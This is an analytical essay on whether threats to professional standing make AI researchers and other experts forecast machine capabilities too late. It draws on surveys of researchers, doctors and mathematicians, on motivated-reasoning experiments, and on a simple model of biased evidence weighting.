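# Does Professional Status Threat Bias AI Researchers' Forecasts of Machine Capability?

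## The claim and where it comes from

AI researchers often forecast when machines will match or overtake people at various kinds of work, and governments and companies have reason to care about these forecasts. One old suspicion is that the forecasters have a personal stake in the answers. Someone whose reputation and self-esteem depend on being clever may find it hard to accept that a machine will soon be cleverer. They might put superhuman machines too far in the future, or doubt that they will come at all, without noticing that wishful thinking influenced their judgment.

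Survey results are consistent with the suspicion that status threat biases researchers' forecasts. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, asked machine learning researchers when AI would outperform people at a range of activities. The researchers' combined forecasts were 2027 for driving a truck, 2031 for working in retail and 2053 for surgery, while AI research, their own job, came decades after surgery. One explanation is self-regard. Another is that researchers know from daily experience how many different tasks their own job involves but know surgery only from the outside.

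### Turing on intellectuals

The suspicion is older than the term "artificial intelligence". Turing (1950) discussed the objections he expected to the idea that machines could think. One of them, which he named "Heads in the Sand", was that the consequences of machines thinking would be "too dreadful", so people should hope that they cannot. He thought that few people said this so openly but that it "affects most of us who think about it at all", because people like to believe that humanity is superior to the rest of creation. He expected the feeling to be "quite strong in intellectual people", because they value thinking more than others do and tend to base their belief in human superiority on it.

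He wrote little else on the point. He cited no observations of actual intellectuals, and he thought the objection called for consolation rather than refutation. He did not dismiss every critic as frightened, since he answered the mathematical and philosophical objections in detail. He was also writing about whether machines could think. Later writers added the question of how fear might affect a forecast date.

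*Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) traces this theme through Turing's lectures and reports from 1947 to 1951. In 1947 Turing told the London Mathematical Society that the "masters" who wrote a computer's programs might refuse to let the machine take over their work, and might make excuses in "well chosen gibberish" whenever anyone suggested it. In a 1948 report he listed, among the objections to intelligent machinery, an unwillingness to admit that humanity could have rivals in intellectual power. He wrote that intellectual people were as unwilling as anyone else because "they have more to lose".

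In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk on the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*, Turing (1951) predicted great opposition from "intellectuals who were afraid of being put out of a job". He added that they would probably be mistaken, since they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying.

The 1950 remark is about standing and the 1951 remark is about income, and a person can have one at risk without the other. A retired mathematician has no salary to lose but may still mind if a program proves better theorems. A well-paid programmer who takes no pride in programming could lose income to a program without feeling any loss of standing. Nathan Meikle, a business professor who studies how people judge AI, gives an example in the University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*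 (exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant percentage). He doesn't mind that a calculator is faster at sums than he is, but "if it's collecting my paycheck, there are going to be problems". The claim examined here concerns standing, so evidence that fear for income explains late forecasts would point to a different cause.

Opposition is also different from disbelief. Anyone who fears losing a job to a machine already believes, at some level, that the machine can do the job. The political scientist Yascha Mounk comes close to making this point in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, where he explains medicine's slow adoption of AI by saying that medical professionals have every incentive to keep machines from replacing them. A doctor who lobbies against a diagnostic program may have an accurate idea of what it can do.

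### Recent versions

Most people who make this argument today apply it to the public. Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist, calls talk of an AI bubble "a societal defense mechanism" in VentureBeat's *AI denial is becoming an enterprise risk*. He thinks people are in the first stage of grief because humans may soon lose their "cognitive supremacy". Noema's *The Five Stages Of AI Grief* uses the same stages to classify Western theories of AI, and Mounk describes attempts to play down the coming changes as "little more than cope". Meikle, in the University of Kansas article, says that people may be in denial because they want humans to stay superior. The experiments behind his remark used several hundred people in the United States and did not focus on AI experts.

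These writers describe something closer to pride in the species than to professional pride. Turing linked the two when he said that intellectuals base their belief in human superiority on thinking, but someone would have to test that link. Rosenberg reports that the AI professionals he talks to are amazed by the pace of progress, and that it leaves many experts overwhelmed and somewhat scared, so his account does not make them look like deniers. He also says that AI is far more capable than most computer scientists predicted five years earlier. That implies their forecasts were too late but does not explain why.

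Mind Matters (2026), replying to Rosenberg, grants that people often play down frightening realities but objects to treating "AI denialism" as a psychological coping mechanism. It defines denialism as rejecting established facts. The objection is a good one when the label replaces an argument, because a sceptic who thinks that progress will slow has made a prediction, and the label doesn't answer the reasons for it.

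Enthusiasts also have wishes that could bias their forecasts. Gonçalves reads Turing as hoping that intelligent machines would surpass intellectuals in positions of power and turn them into ordinary people. Turing also forecast that in about fifty years a computer would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. Someone looking for motives could find one behind that date, or behind a warning of dangerous machines, since the person giving the warning gains in reputation if the machines arrive. Testing only sceptics for motives would therefore be of little use.

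### The terms

*Professional status threat* is information suggesting that the skill a person is respected for, or respects themselves for, is worth less than they thought. A translator who is proud of her accuracy faces this threat when she reads that a free program makes fewer mistakes than she does, whether or not she loses any work.

*Motivated reasoning* means weighing evidence in a way that favours a conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. Meikle's example in the University of Kansas article is a man whose lifetime odds of cancer are 40%. He does not want cancer, so he gives too much weight to a true fact, his years of good health, and puts his odds at 20%.

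*Forecast bias* is error that runs in one direction across many forecasts, rather than scattering around the right answer. If a builder finishes ten out of ten kitchens later than he promised, his estimates are biased, but if he finishes five late and five early, they are only scattered. A single missed forecast, however large the error, isn't enough to distinguish bias from scatter. Bias also doesn't imply a motive, since a builder who is always late may simply be bad at adding up the hours a job takes.

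*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days and it rains on about seventy of them, she is well calibrated for 70% forecasts.

A *base rate* is how often something has happened in comparable past cases, and forecasters use it as a starting point. If three of the last twenty drugs of some type passed their trials, 15% is a sensible first guess at the next one's chance of passing. Base rates matter here because they give sceptics a reason for doubt unrelated to pride. Someone who has watched many promised breakthroughs fail to arrive can reasonably expect the next one to fail too.

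Turing had noticed something like this alternative. People kept telling him that a machine would never be kind, have a sense of humour, or do something really new, and he thought that most such statements came from what he called scientific induction. A person has seen thousands of machines, all ugly and each good for one narrow purpose, and concludes that machines have to be that way. Turing thought this was bad induction from too small a sample, and compared it to English children deciding that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. People would make this mistake whether or not they were vain, so Turing's paper contains both the explanation from self-regard and an early form of its main rival.

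### Doubt about what?

The claim is about doubts over AI's capability, which have no simple relation to doubts over its danger. A person may expect superhuman machines within ten years and think them safe, or expect them in a century and want work on the risks to start now. A researcher who says "I am not worried" therefore hasn't said when they expect such machines. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked 2,778 AI researchers about the two separately. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction.

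Mounk divides scepticism differently, into the views that AI is incompetent, that it only matches patterns and has no real intelligence, and that it will not change the economy much. Only the first bears directly on a capability forecast. An economist can expect machines to do every task by 2040 and still expect firms to take decades to reorganise around them. The second view complicates the claim that status threat biases forecasts, because it lets an expert protect his pride without lowering his forecast. He can accept that a machine will do everything he does and insist that it understands none of it.

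### Three links

Put as a causal chain, the claim is:

1. Capable machines threaten the expert's standing.
2. The threat changes how the expert weighs evidence about machines.
3. The changed weighing moves the expert's forecast.

If machines threaten AI researchers' professional status, the researchers should show some sense of loss when they learn that a machine does well at the work they are respected for. The loss should be greatest among those who care most about being good at that work, and it should appear even when no one's income is at risk. The public's reaction can't show whether researchers feel this loss, because researchers build the machines and may take credit for them.

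Researchers could test whether threat changes how experts weigh evidence by randomly dividing them into two groups, threatening the standing of one group, and showing both the same test results for a new program. If threat biases their judgment, the threatened experts should find more fault than the others with signs of capability, but not with signs of failure. If they find more fault with both, they have become more careful in general. Relieving the threat should narrow the difference between the groups. Psychologists often try to relieve threat with self-affirmation, usually a short exercise in which people write about a personal value.

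Threat must then change the forecast, and it may not, as the expert who falls back on "real understanding" shows. Threatened experts would have to give later dates or lower probabilities than unthreatened experts with the same information. Even this would show only that threat had an influence. If a threatened expert says 2045 and an unthreatened one says 2035, the threatened expert may still be right. To show that the influence is a bias, one would have to compare many forecasts with outcomes and find that the threatened experts' dates were too late more often than too early.

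A chain like this is less likely to hold than any of its links. If each of the three links had a 70% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain would have about a 34% chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The effect on the average forecast can also be smaller than the effect on a threatened expert's forecast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that threat leads an expert to discount enough evidence to add two years to a forecast. If only half of all experts feel threatened, the average forecast is one year later.

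### A strong version and a weak one

The strong version of the claim is that status threat explains most expert scepticism about superhuman machines. The weak version is that it makes experts' forecasts measurably later, though they hold those forecasts mainly for other reasons. Suppose experts predict a milestone for 2060 and it arrives in 2040. If the strong version explains that error, they would have said 2050 or earlier without the threat. If only the weak version is true, they might have said 2058.

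People who argue about this tend to switch between the weak and strong versions of the claim. Evidence that threat has some effect supports the weak version, but people then use it to dismiss sceptics wholesale, which would require the strong version.

The weak version is much easier to believe, but it would be hard to find in survey answers. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when to expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others about full automation of labour (FAOL), when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but the researchers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116. Grace and colleagues do not know why, though they suspect a framing effect, in which different wordings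 of logically the same question get different answers. If wounded pride pushed forecasts back by a year or two, the effect would be very hard to see next to a gap of nearly seventy years.

The strong version is easier to refute. If people with no professional standing at stake look at the same information and come out as sceptical as the AI researchers, then professional status threat cannot be what explains most of the researchers' scepticism. (One could reply that the outsiders are guarding the pride of the species, but that is a different claim and would need its own evidence.)

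## Whether capable machines threaten AI researchers' standing

There is some evidence about people's pride in their species. Stanford researchers Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin noticed that when people talked about AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, they often turned to what AI still couldn't do. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes the experiments they then ran (Santoro and Monin, 2023).

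Santoro and Monin drew up a list of 20 human attributes and asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each. For ten, including using logic and remembering things, people saw a small gap between humans and AI. For the other ten, including having a sense of humour and being moral, they saw a large one. Around 800 people then read an article about either an AI revolution or trees, and rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to the attributes that people thought AI lacked. Santoro and Monin got the same result when they simply told participants that AI was improving. In their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they report nearly 5,000 participants across four experiments.

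This is indirect evidence of threat. Participants who had read about AI didn't rate logic as any less essential. Santoro and Monin had expected them to, because someone whose self-respect rests on reasoning well could protect it by deciding that reasoning is less important. The participants may have raised their ratings of humour and morality without feeling any loss, since an article about computers makes people think of how they differ from computers. People also don't always defend humanity against a humanlike machine. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports experiments in which people who saw social and emotional abilities in a machine came to see actual people as less human.

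Milanova and Wang (2026), in *When AI Does the Work*, came closer to studying the value of a skill. They showed 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands identical slogans for public health campaigns, and randomly told each person that either an AI system or a human professional had written them. People found less meaning in the task when they thought AI had written the slogans. But both samples came from the general population, and presumably few participants had a reputation for writing slogans.

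### Doctors

In *Identity Threats as a Reason for Resistance to Artificial Intelligence*, Jussupow, Spohrer and Heinzl (2022) surveyed 164 medical students and 42 experienced physicians between autumn 2017 and spring 2019, recruited through medical groups on social media and personal contacts. Everyone read about "Sherlock", a program for recommending treatments that the researchers based on IBM's Watson. Its recommendations supposedly agreed 90% of the time with those of renowned tumour boards, the panels of specialists who decide how to treat a cancer.

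Jussupow and colleagues measured "self-threat" with statements such as "Using Sherlock undermines my sense of self-worth". They asked separately about threats to recognition, such as physicians losing their expert status, and threats to capabilities, such as losing control over medical decisions.

The students averaged 2.78 on a six-point scale of self-threat and the physicians 1.92, a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Both averages were below the midpoint of 3.5, so both groups on average disagreed that Sherlock hurt their self-worth. On a five-point scale of threats to recognition, the students averaged 3.05, almost exactly the midpoint, and the physicians 2.38. Some of these people felt threatened, but the reaction was far from general.

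With the other measures held constant, each extra point of fear for recognition was associated with about half a point more self-threat, but it had almost no direct link with resistance to using Sherlock (0.06 of a point, which could easily be chance). Fear of losing capabilities did have a direct link with resistance, at 0.40 of a point. Jussupow and colleagues conclude that fear for recognition increases resistance only through self-threat. (Their abstract says that self-threat was associated with less resistance, but the correlation in their results is positive, at 0.49.) Many doctors who resist such a program may therefore just want to keep making their own decisions, and they could still believe that the program works.

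Jussupow and colleagues also asked respondents whether such systems would matter only in the distant future, were unlikely to be technically feasible, or seemed too abstract. Agreement had a correlation of 0.31 with self-threat, so the more threatened respondents tended to see the systems as more distant, as the claim predicts. The correlation accounts for about 9% of the variation and does not establish causation. People who knew less about such systems were slightly more threatened and also more inclined to think them distant, so lack of knowledge may explain part of the correlation. Jussupow and colleagues treated perceived distance as something that affects threat and did not test the reverse.

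### Mathematicians

In 2026, mathematicians could react to real examples of capable machines rather than imagined ones. In July, a mathematician at Anthropic announced that the company's model Claude Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions. Soon afterwards, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved ten major open problems.

Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, surveyed 268 people, mostly graduate students and postdocs, from nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October. Of these, 69.9% thought their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) lists more of the survey's results. Only 9% thought their chance had risen. Motivation to do research had fallen for 77%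 and risen for 10%, and 76% expected a harder time getting a tenured job. If AI solved a problem they were working on, 86 respondents said they would be "very unhappy" and 6 said they would be "very happy".

The answers about jobs could come entirely from fear for income, so the written comments are better evidence about standing. One respondent spent two weeks on a technical proof that turned out to be wrong, and AI then immediately found a much shorter one. The respondent now felt that coming up with technical proofs was "meaningless". Another had been asked by several professors to check AI-generated proofs and found this insulting because it reduced the role "from collaborator to machine checker". A third asked how hiring committees would "know that I'm smart if an AI can replicate my papers". Standing and income can't really be separated in that last case, because young mathematicians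 get jobs through their reputations. Some respondents felt little loss. One was "relatively relaxed" because pushing the frontier forward had never been the main point, which fits the prediction that threat is greatest for people who care most about being good at the work.

People chose whether to answer the survey, and those who were upset about AI may have been keener to do so. The survey also did not include the question that matters most here, which is how competent mathematicians think AI is. One respondent complained about this omission and found AI "deeply incompetent at original research". Another clearly felt threatened and also gave an early forecast. They had become more productive with AI but thought it might overtake them at the remaining parts of the job "in the next year or so", which made them much more pessimistic about the future.

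For *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, an Understanding AI reporter spoke to over 20 mathematicians in Philadelphia, from incoming graduate students to prominent professors, and was surprised to find many optimistic. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) calls AI "a fantastic tool" for him at this stage in his career. But senior mathematicians can feel threatened too. Coda Story quotes Tasmin Chu, a PhD student at the California Institute of Technology, who called language models "an existential threat to the mathematical community" and wrote that top mathematicians she knew were "crashing out".

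Still, younger people seem to feel more threatened, in mathematics as in medicine. Attitudes across academia differ slightly in the same direction. Oxford University Press' *A generational divide*, which surveyed 2,300 researchers, found that 25% of those early in their careers held sceptical or challenging views of AI, compared with 19% of those later on. Turing's remark that intellectuals have "more to lose" would suggest the opposite. Established professors do have more reputation to lose, but everybody knows that the work behind it was done without AI. One of the mathematicians in the survey made this point about senior colleagues, and added that nobody would fire a tenured professor. If feeling threatened does lead researchers to forecast later dates for capable machines, the effect may be larger among doctoral students than among the famous sceptics people usually have in mind.

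### Why AI researchers are an awkward case

Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, a group of philosophers and students at Boston University, argue that AI threatens the status of intellectuals by making their "cognitive capital" abundant and less valuable, and that this leads them to accept weak arguments against AI. They quote the psychologist Paul Bloom, who compares asking academics about ChatGPT to asking taxi drivers about Uber. Many AI researchers are also academics, but they built the technology, whereas doctors did not build Sherlock and most mathematicians did not build the programs that prove theorems. Kumar and colleagues suspect the heads of AI companies of believing their own hype, for much the same reason that they suspect the critics.

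Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field concerned with getting computers to handle human language, about how large language models had changed it. Several described gains in standing. Sam Bowman, a professor who later joined Anthropic, went from a "relatively sleepy field" to having lunch with people who were meeting the Pope and the President in the same month. Christopher Callison-Burch, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, was invited to testify before Congress. Nazneen Rajani's early work on reproducing ChatGPT led to funding for a start-up.

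People who have gained this much from a technology have a reason to hope that it will soon matter even more. If self-regard affects their forecasts, it should make the predicted dates too early. Evidence that the technology fails could then be as unwelcome to them as evidence that it works is to a threatened expert. Computer scientist Yejin Choi told Quanta Magazine that some people reacted "almost as if I'd hurt their baby" when she showed in late 2023 that the latest GPT models were bad at multiplying three- and four-digit numbers.

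The direction of the bias depends on what a researcher is respected for. A machine that writes good code lowers the standing of people respected for their coding, but raises the standing of people who helped build it. Many AI researchers have both written code and helped build such machines.

### Researchers whose methods lost out

The clearest accounts of threat within AI come from NLP researchers whose methods became obsolete. In 2020 Callison-Burch got early access to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, and tried it on the problems his recent PhD students had solved in their dissertations. He thought he could reproduce in a month what had taken a student five years, and he describes what followed as a "career-existential crisis". After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, according to Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI, many of the problems researchers were working on disappeared "in a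 day". At a leading conference the following week, people asked whether it would be the last one on NLP. Some PhD students formed support groups, and Liam Dugan, then a student, said that many research directions had "nothing intellectual about them left".

No income was at stake when a student showed Christiane Fellbaum, who teaches linguistics and computer science at Princeton, a paper with her name on it and asked her some questions about it. She leafed through it, trying to refresh her memory, until he burst out laughing and told her that ChatGPT had written it in her style. She went into class wondering what she was going to do.

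The first link holds for at least some AI researchers. It is much less clear whether feeling threatened made them doubt the machines, because in several of these accounts the distress began when the researcher stopped doubting. Callison-Burch had his crisis because he concluded GPT-3 could do the work. Christopher Potts, who chairs Stanford's linguistics department, set out to show his group that GPT-3 was a "party trick" by giving it logic questions he expected it to fail. After several attempts, he told them it was much more than that. Anna Rogers, a computer scientist in Copenhagen, says she isn't concerned because she doesn't think language is a solved problem, and that people would only have reason to get upset if they thought it was.

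Rogers's remark suggests why the claim is hard to test with a questionnaire. People who expect machines to overtake them next year have much more reason to feel threatened than people who think machines are far from matching them. This alone would produce a correlation between feeling threatened and giving early dates. If threat also led people to give later dates, the two effects could cancel out, so finding no correlation would not show that threat has no influence. Jussupow and colleagues avoided some of this problem by describing the same capable program to everyone.

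These accounts are also memories, some of them about five years old, and they come from people whom journalists chose to interview. Someone who resisted the evidence for a year may now remember accepting it in an afternoon.

If threat biases these researchers, it should lead them to forecast later dates for machine capabilities, especially on the tasks on which they built their careers. It could instead lead them to insist that the machines don't really understand language, without changing their forecasts. The NLP researchers who argued about "understanding" in 2020 often disagreed about how to describe the models as well as what the models could do.

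### Academics, laboratory staff and people automating themselves

The field's success no longer means success for academics without large computing budgets. Beltagy compares the largest models to the Large Hadron Collider, because researchers need something that expensive to advance the field. R. Thomas McCoy, a linguist at Yale, says that ChatGPT made whole categories of research uninteresting or impractical for academics. These academics lose standing if progress depends mainly on scale, which they can't afford, but would gain standing if progress required a new idea. Status threat should therefore make them too doubtful about scaling rather than about machine intelligence in general. McCoy also says that any professor whose work is close to AI now gets treated as an AI person. For some, that raises their standing, which would have the opposite effect on their forecasts.

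Staff at the frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable models, gain the most from the field's success. If concern for their standing biases their forecasts, they should predict late arrival only for machines that take over their own research, and early arrival for nearly everything else. Field (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the laboratory researchers. This fits the prediction but could also have other explanations, such as access to different information.

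Many laboratory staff expect machines to take over their own research soon. The Attack Surface, a newsletter, reports that 1,224 employees of frontier companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, signed a statement that their companies "could be close to automating AI research". The phrase contains no date, and people who doubted it presumably didn't sign, so we can't infer from it what the average employee thinks. But it does show that many people can expect machines to soon take over the work they are paid and admired for, and say so in public. Perhaps they expect to be remembered for automating it.

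Researchers whose daily work AI is already taking over could be in any of these groups. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) is an unusually detailed forecast by one of them, a researcher who writes about AI progress. In February he gave AI agents three of his own tasks, and none of the results were good enough for him to use. He gave a 50% chance that AI could rebuild an interactive economic model by late 2027, publish a finished article online by mid-2028, and write an article to his standard by late 2028 or early 2029. But he expected to keep his job for "a handful more years" after machines could do large chunks of it. He reasoned that when AI takes over one part of a job, the difficulty moves to another. For example, if a program wrote better podcast questions than he and his colleagues did, they would still have to think of good follow-ups during the conversation.

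His argument would be just as good if someone else made it about his job, though a suspicious reader could say that he was protecting his pride by always finding one more thing that only he could do. The argument may also explain why the researchers in Grace and colleagues' first survey expected machines to take so long to do the researchers' own work. If the claim is right, this group's forecast dates should be too late for their own work and roughly right for other people's. Testing this would require asking equally well-informed outsiders about the same job.

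These opposing biases can cancel out in an average. In a hypothetical survey, 30% of researchers feel threatened and give dates three years later than they otherwise would, 45% feel flattered and give dates two years earlier, and the rest are unaffected. The average date moves by 0.30 × 3 − 0.45 × 2 = 0 years, although self-regard has changed three-quarters of the answers. With slightly more flattered researchers, the average would be too early. The claim that status threat makes forecasts late is therefore best tested on people whose skills could lose value and who would get little credit for the progress, such as language researchers whose methods were replaced and academics who can't afford to train large models.

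## How a wish can change an estimate

Threatened experts can't change a forecast just by wanting to, because the number still has to seem right to them. Psychologists argued for years over whether wishes affect beliefs at all. Critics in the 1970s pointed out that people might reach flattering conclusions because those conclusions fitted what they already believed, as Kunda (1990) recounts in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*. Kunda reviewed the experiments and concluded that wishes do affect reasoning, but only within limits.

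### How people reason towards a conclusion

Kunda distinguishes wanting to be accurate from wanting to reach a particular conclusion. In her theory, people who want a particular conclusion still try to be rational. They look for a justification that would persuade a neutral observer and accept the conclusion only if they find one. The wish affects which facts and rules they recall while they look. They don't notice what they failed to recall, so they keep an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase Kunda borrows from two other psychologists.

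Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong led some people to see introversion as desirable and others to see extraversion that way, then asked them for memories of their own behaviour. People led to value introversion recalled more introverted behaviour. In a related experiment, extraverts and introverts both changed how they rated themselves, but the extraverts still rated themselves as considerably more extraverted.

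If experts reason about AI in this way, a wish should move their forecasts only as far as the evidence allows. A mathematician who has just watched a program prove a theorem can't easily conclude that programs can't prove theorems, but he can conclude that this theorem was unusually well suited to a program. Forecasts of dates decades away can move much further, because little evidence bears on them directly. The University of Kansas article on Meikle's experiments likewise notes that motivated reasoning appears most often when the facts are ambiguous.

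Kunda was unsure how much a wish affects reasoning. It may only determine which question people ask themselves. People checking an idea tend to look for examples that fit it, whether or not they want it to be true, so someone who asks "Is my job safe?" will mostly think of reasons why it is. One expert might list what machines still can't do, while another lists what they learned to do last year. The two experts' forecasts could then differ by decades, even if both lists are accurate.

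### Finding reasons

People also search selectively outside their own memories. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, studied how people search with tools such as Google and ChatGPT. Narrow searches limited how far people changed their beliefs, and prompting them to correct for this did little. Broader results, from a search engine and a chatbot that Leung and Urminsky had built, encouraged people to change their minds. An expert who searches for "reasoning failures in language models" will find plenty of them, and he may have chosen those words either because he hopes the models fail or because he expects them to.

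A wish can also affect which rule of inference people use. Kunda describes an experiment by Ginossar and Trope about a hit-and-run accident in which a witness says the car was green. The participants learned how reliable the witness was and what share of cars were green. People usually ignore this base rate. But when participants were asked to answer as the lawyer for the company with the green cars, they used it, and gave a much lower chance that the car was green when green cars were rare.

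The participants who pretended to be lawyers were right to use the base rate, and Kunda adds that they may have thought harder than the others. Similarly, an AI sceptic who points to decades of failed predictions could have a good argument that he would have overlooked if it had supported AI's capabilities. If we discovered this bias, we would learn something about how he chooses arguments, but it wouldn't make his argument weaker.

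### Judging unwelcome results

Sherman and Kunda gave people a detailed description of a study on caffeine and a serious disease. In one version caffeine helped the disease progress, and in the other it held the disease back. Heavy consumers of caffeine were less persuaded by the first version, and light consumers were less persuaded by the second. People who had received unwelcome news also listed fewer strengths in the study's methods and rated the methods as less sound. They could still tell the strong parts of the study from the weak ones, but they thought the strong parts were less strong.

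Lord, Ross and Lepper had found something similar among supporters and opponents of capital punishment. Each participant read one study that found that capital punishment deterred crime and one that didn't. People criticised the study that contradicted them, saying that its sample was too small or that the researchers hadn't controlled for something important. These are reasonable criticisms, and the participants seem to have thought they were applying ordinary standards. But Lord and colleagues had given them a list of criticisms. When people read a single study without the list, both sides moved towards its conclusion. Kunda infers that people refute unwelcome evidence if they can and otherwise believe it.

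AI researchers can usually think of reasons to doubt a result without help. They know, for example, that a model may do well on a test because the questions were in its training data. They are right to check for this, but checking only after good results would be motivated reasoning.

A wish may also affect when people stop looking for evidence. Peter Ditto and David Lopez tested this in *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), and Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* quotes the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's description of the experiment. Ditto and Lopez told people they were testing them for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put saliva on a strip and waited to see if it turned green. Some believed green meant they had the deficiency, and others believed it meant they were healthy. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed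 colour. Those hoping for green waited much longer before accepting the result. They were also more likely to repeat the test, and they thought of more irregularities in their recent lives that might have spoiled it.

In another experiment, people judged a student's intelligence from a stack of cards with mostly discouraging information, and could stop whenever they had made up their minds. Those who liked the student kept turning over cards in the hope of finding something good. Those who disliked him "turned over a few cards, shrugged and called it a day", according to Gilbert, quoted in Decision Science News. A researcher behaves in much the same way if he stops testing a new program after it fails on one hard problem, but would have tried ten more problems if it had succeeded.

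The saliva test results can also be explained without wishful thinking. Kunda made this point about two earlier experiments with the same fictitious deficiency, in which people with a bad result rated the test as less accurate. Students tend to assume they are healthier than average, so they could reasonably infer that a test is poor if it finds something wrong with them. Someone nearly certain of being healthy also has good reason to wait longer for the colour that means health.

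### Changing the definition

An expert can accept every result and still keep forecasting a late date by changing what the forecast is about. Most people think they are above average on many traits. Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg found that this tendency is stronger for vague traits, such as sensitivity, than for clear ones. Everyone can be above average in sensitivity if each person defines it by their own strengths. The tendency became weaker when the researchers supplied a specific definition.

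People can also revise their estimate of how hard a task is. Klein and Kunda told participants that they would play a history trivia game with a man who had just got a perfect score in a sample round. Some expected him to be their partner, and others their opponent. Compared with the future partners, the future opponents rated him as less good at history, though still better than average. They also thought that the average student was better at the game and that luck mattered more. An expert who decides that a test was easy after a program has passed it may be doing the same thing, or may have learned something true about the test.

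Many of the milestones AI researchers are asked to forecast are vague enough for them to adjust the definitions. A forecast of when machines will do "AI research" depends on whether the term includes choosing the problem, persuading a funder and supervising a student. Even high-level machine intelligence, which covers *every* task, leaves a forecaster free to think of more tasks. If experts protect their standing mainly by adjusting definitions, their forecasts should be too late for broad milestones and about right for narrow ones with an exact test, such as a stated score on a named exam.

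A wish may even change how people interpret an estimate without changing the number. In an experiment by Arrowood and Ross, people who had prepared hard for a test thought they were more likely to have to take it than people who had prepared little did. Yet both groups gave the same percentages when they estimated the chance for people in their situation generally. Kunda suggests that a person can read 60% as "slightly likely" or "somewhat likely", depending on which they prefer. Two researchers could therefore give the same date in a survey while one tells journalists that superhuman machines are far off and the other says they are coming.

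### A model with unequal weights

A small model can show how much difference harsher judgment makes. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. A finding's likelihood ratio is how much more probable the finding is if the claim is true than if it is false. A reasoner without bias multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio of each independent finding, which is the same as adding logarithms. To represent bias, give each finding a weight, *w*:

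log(final odds) = log(prior odds) + *w*₁ log(LR₁) + *w*₂ log(LR₂) + …

Each weight is 1 for an unbiased reasoner. A motivated reasoner gives weights below 1 to unwelcome findings.

Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20% chance that machines will be able to do her job within ten years. She then reads six findings. Four each double the odds and two each halve them. In base-2 logarithms, the prior odds of 1 to 4 are −2, each doubling adds 1 and each halving subtracts 1. If she gives every finding full weight, she ends at −2 + 4 − 2 = 0, which is even odds, or 50%. If she gives half weight to the four findings that threaten her, she ends at −2 + 2 − 2 = −2, which is the 20% she started with, even though she took some account of every finding.

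| How the expert weighs the six findings | Final probability |
|---|---|
| Full weight to all | 50% |
| Half weight to signs of capability | 20% |
| Half weight to signs of failure | 67% |
| Half weight to all | 33% |

The third row could describe an enthusiast who built the machines. The last row describes an expert who distrusts new findings in general and also ends up below 50%, so we can't tell from a low forecast alone whether the forecaster discounted one kind of evidence or all of it.

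A modest difference in probability can produce a large difference in dates. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, a 50% chance within ten years puts the median date ten years away, while a 20% chance puts it about 31 years away.

The effect also depends on how mixed the evidence is. If an expert gives signs of capability half weight, two of them cancel one sign of failure, so she will never change her mind if she keeps seeing them in that proportion. If signs of capability outnumber signs of failure by four to one, each batch of five findings multiplies an unbiased expert's odds by eight and the biased expert's odds by two, so the biased expert also changes her mind, but more slowly. This kind of bias should therefore distort estimates most when machines succeed and fail about equally often, and its effect should fade as failures become rare.

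Early stopping works differently. Suppose each finding is equally likely to double the odds or halve them, and a sceptic reads up to three findings but stops as soon as the evidence so far counts against the machines overall. He has a 5 in 8 chance of ending with evidence against them, compared with 1 in 2 for someone who always reads all three. But he never sees three failures in a row, because he stops after the first. On the logarithmic scale, his average conclusion is the same as that of someone who reads all three. In a large group, early stopping would therefore produce more sceptics but fewer extreme ones, and it could move a survey's median answer without moving the average.

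### Whether expertise protects

Experts know more objections they could raise against an unwelcome result, but they also know which ones are weak, which should make it harder for them to fool themselves. The 2025 paper *Biased and Biasing* calls it a fallacy that experience protects people from bias, and cites research in which experts in the justice and legal systems were as susceptible as novices. It explains that experience strengthens expectations and makes attention more selective. Both effects would occur even in an expert with no stake in the answer, so the finding is better evidence that experts are biased than that pride is what biases them.

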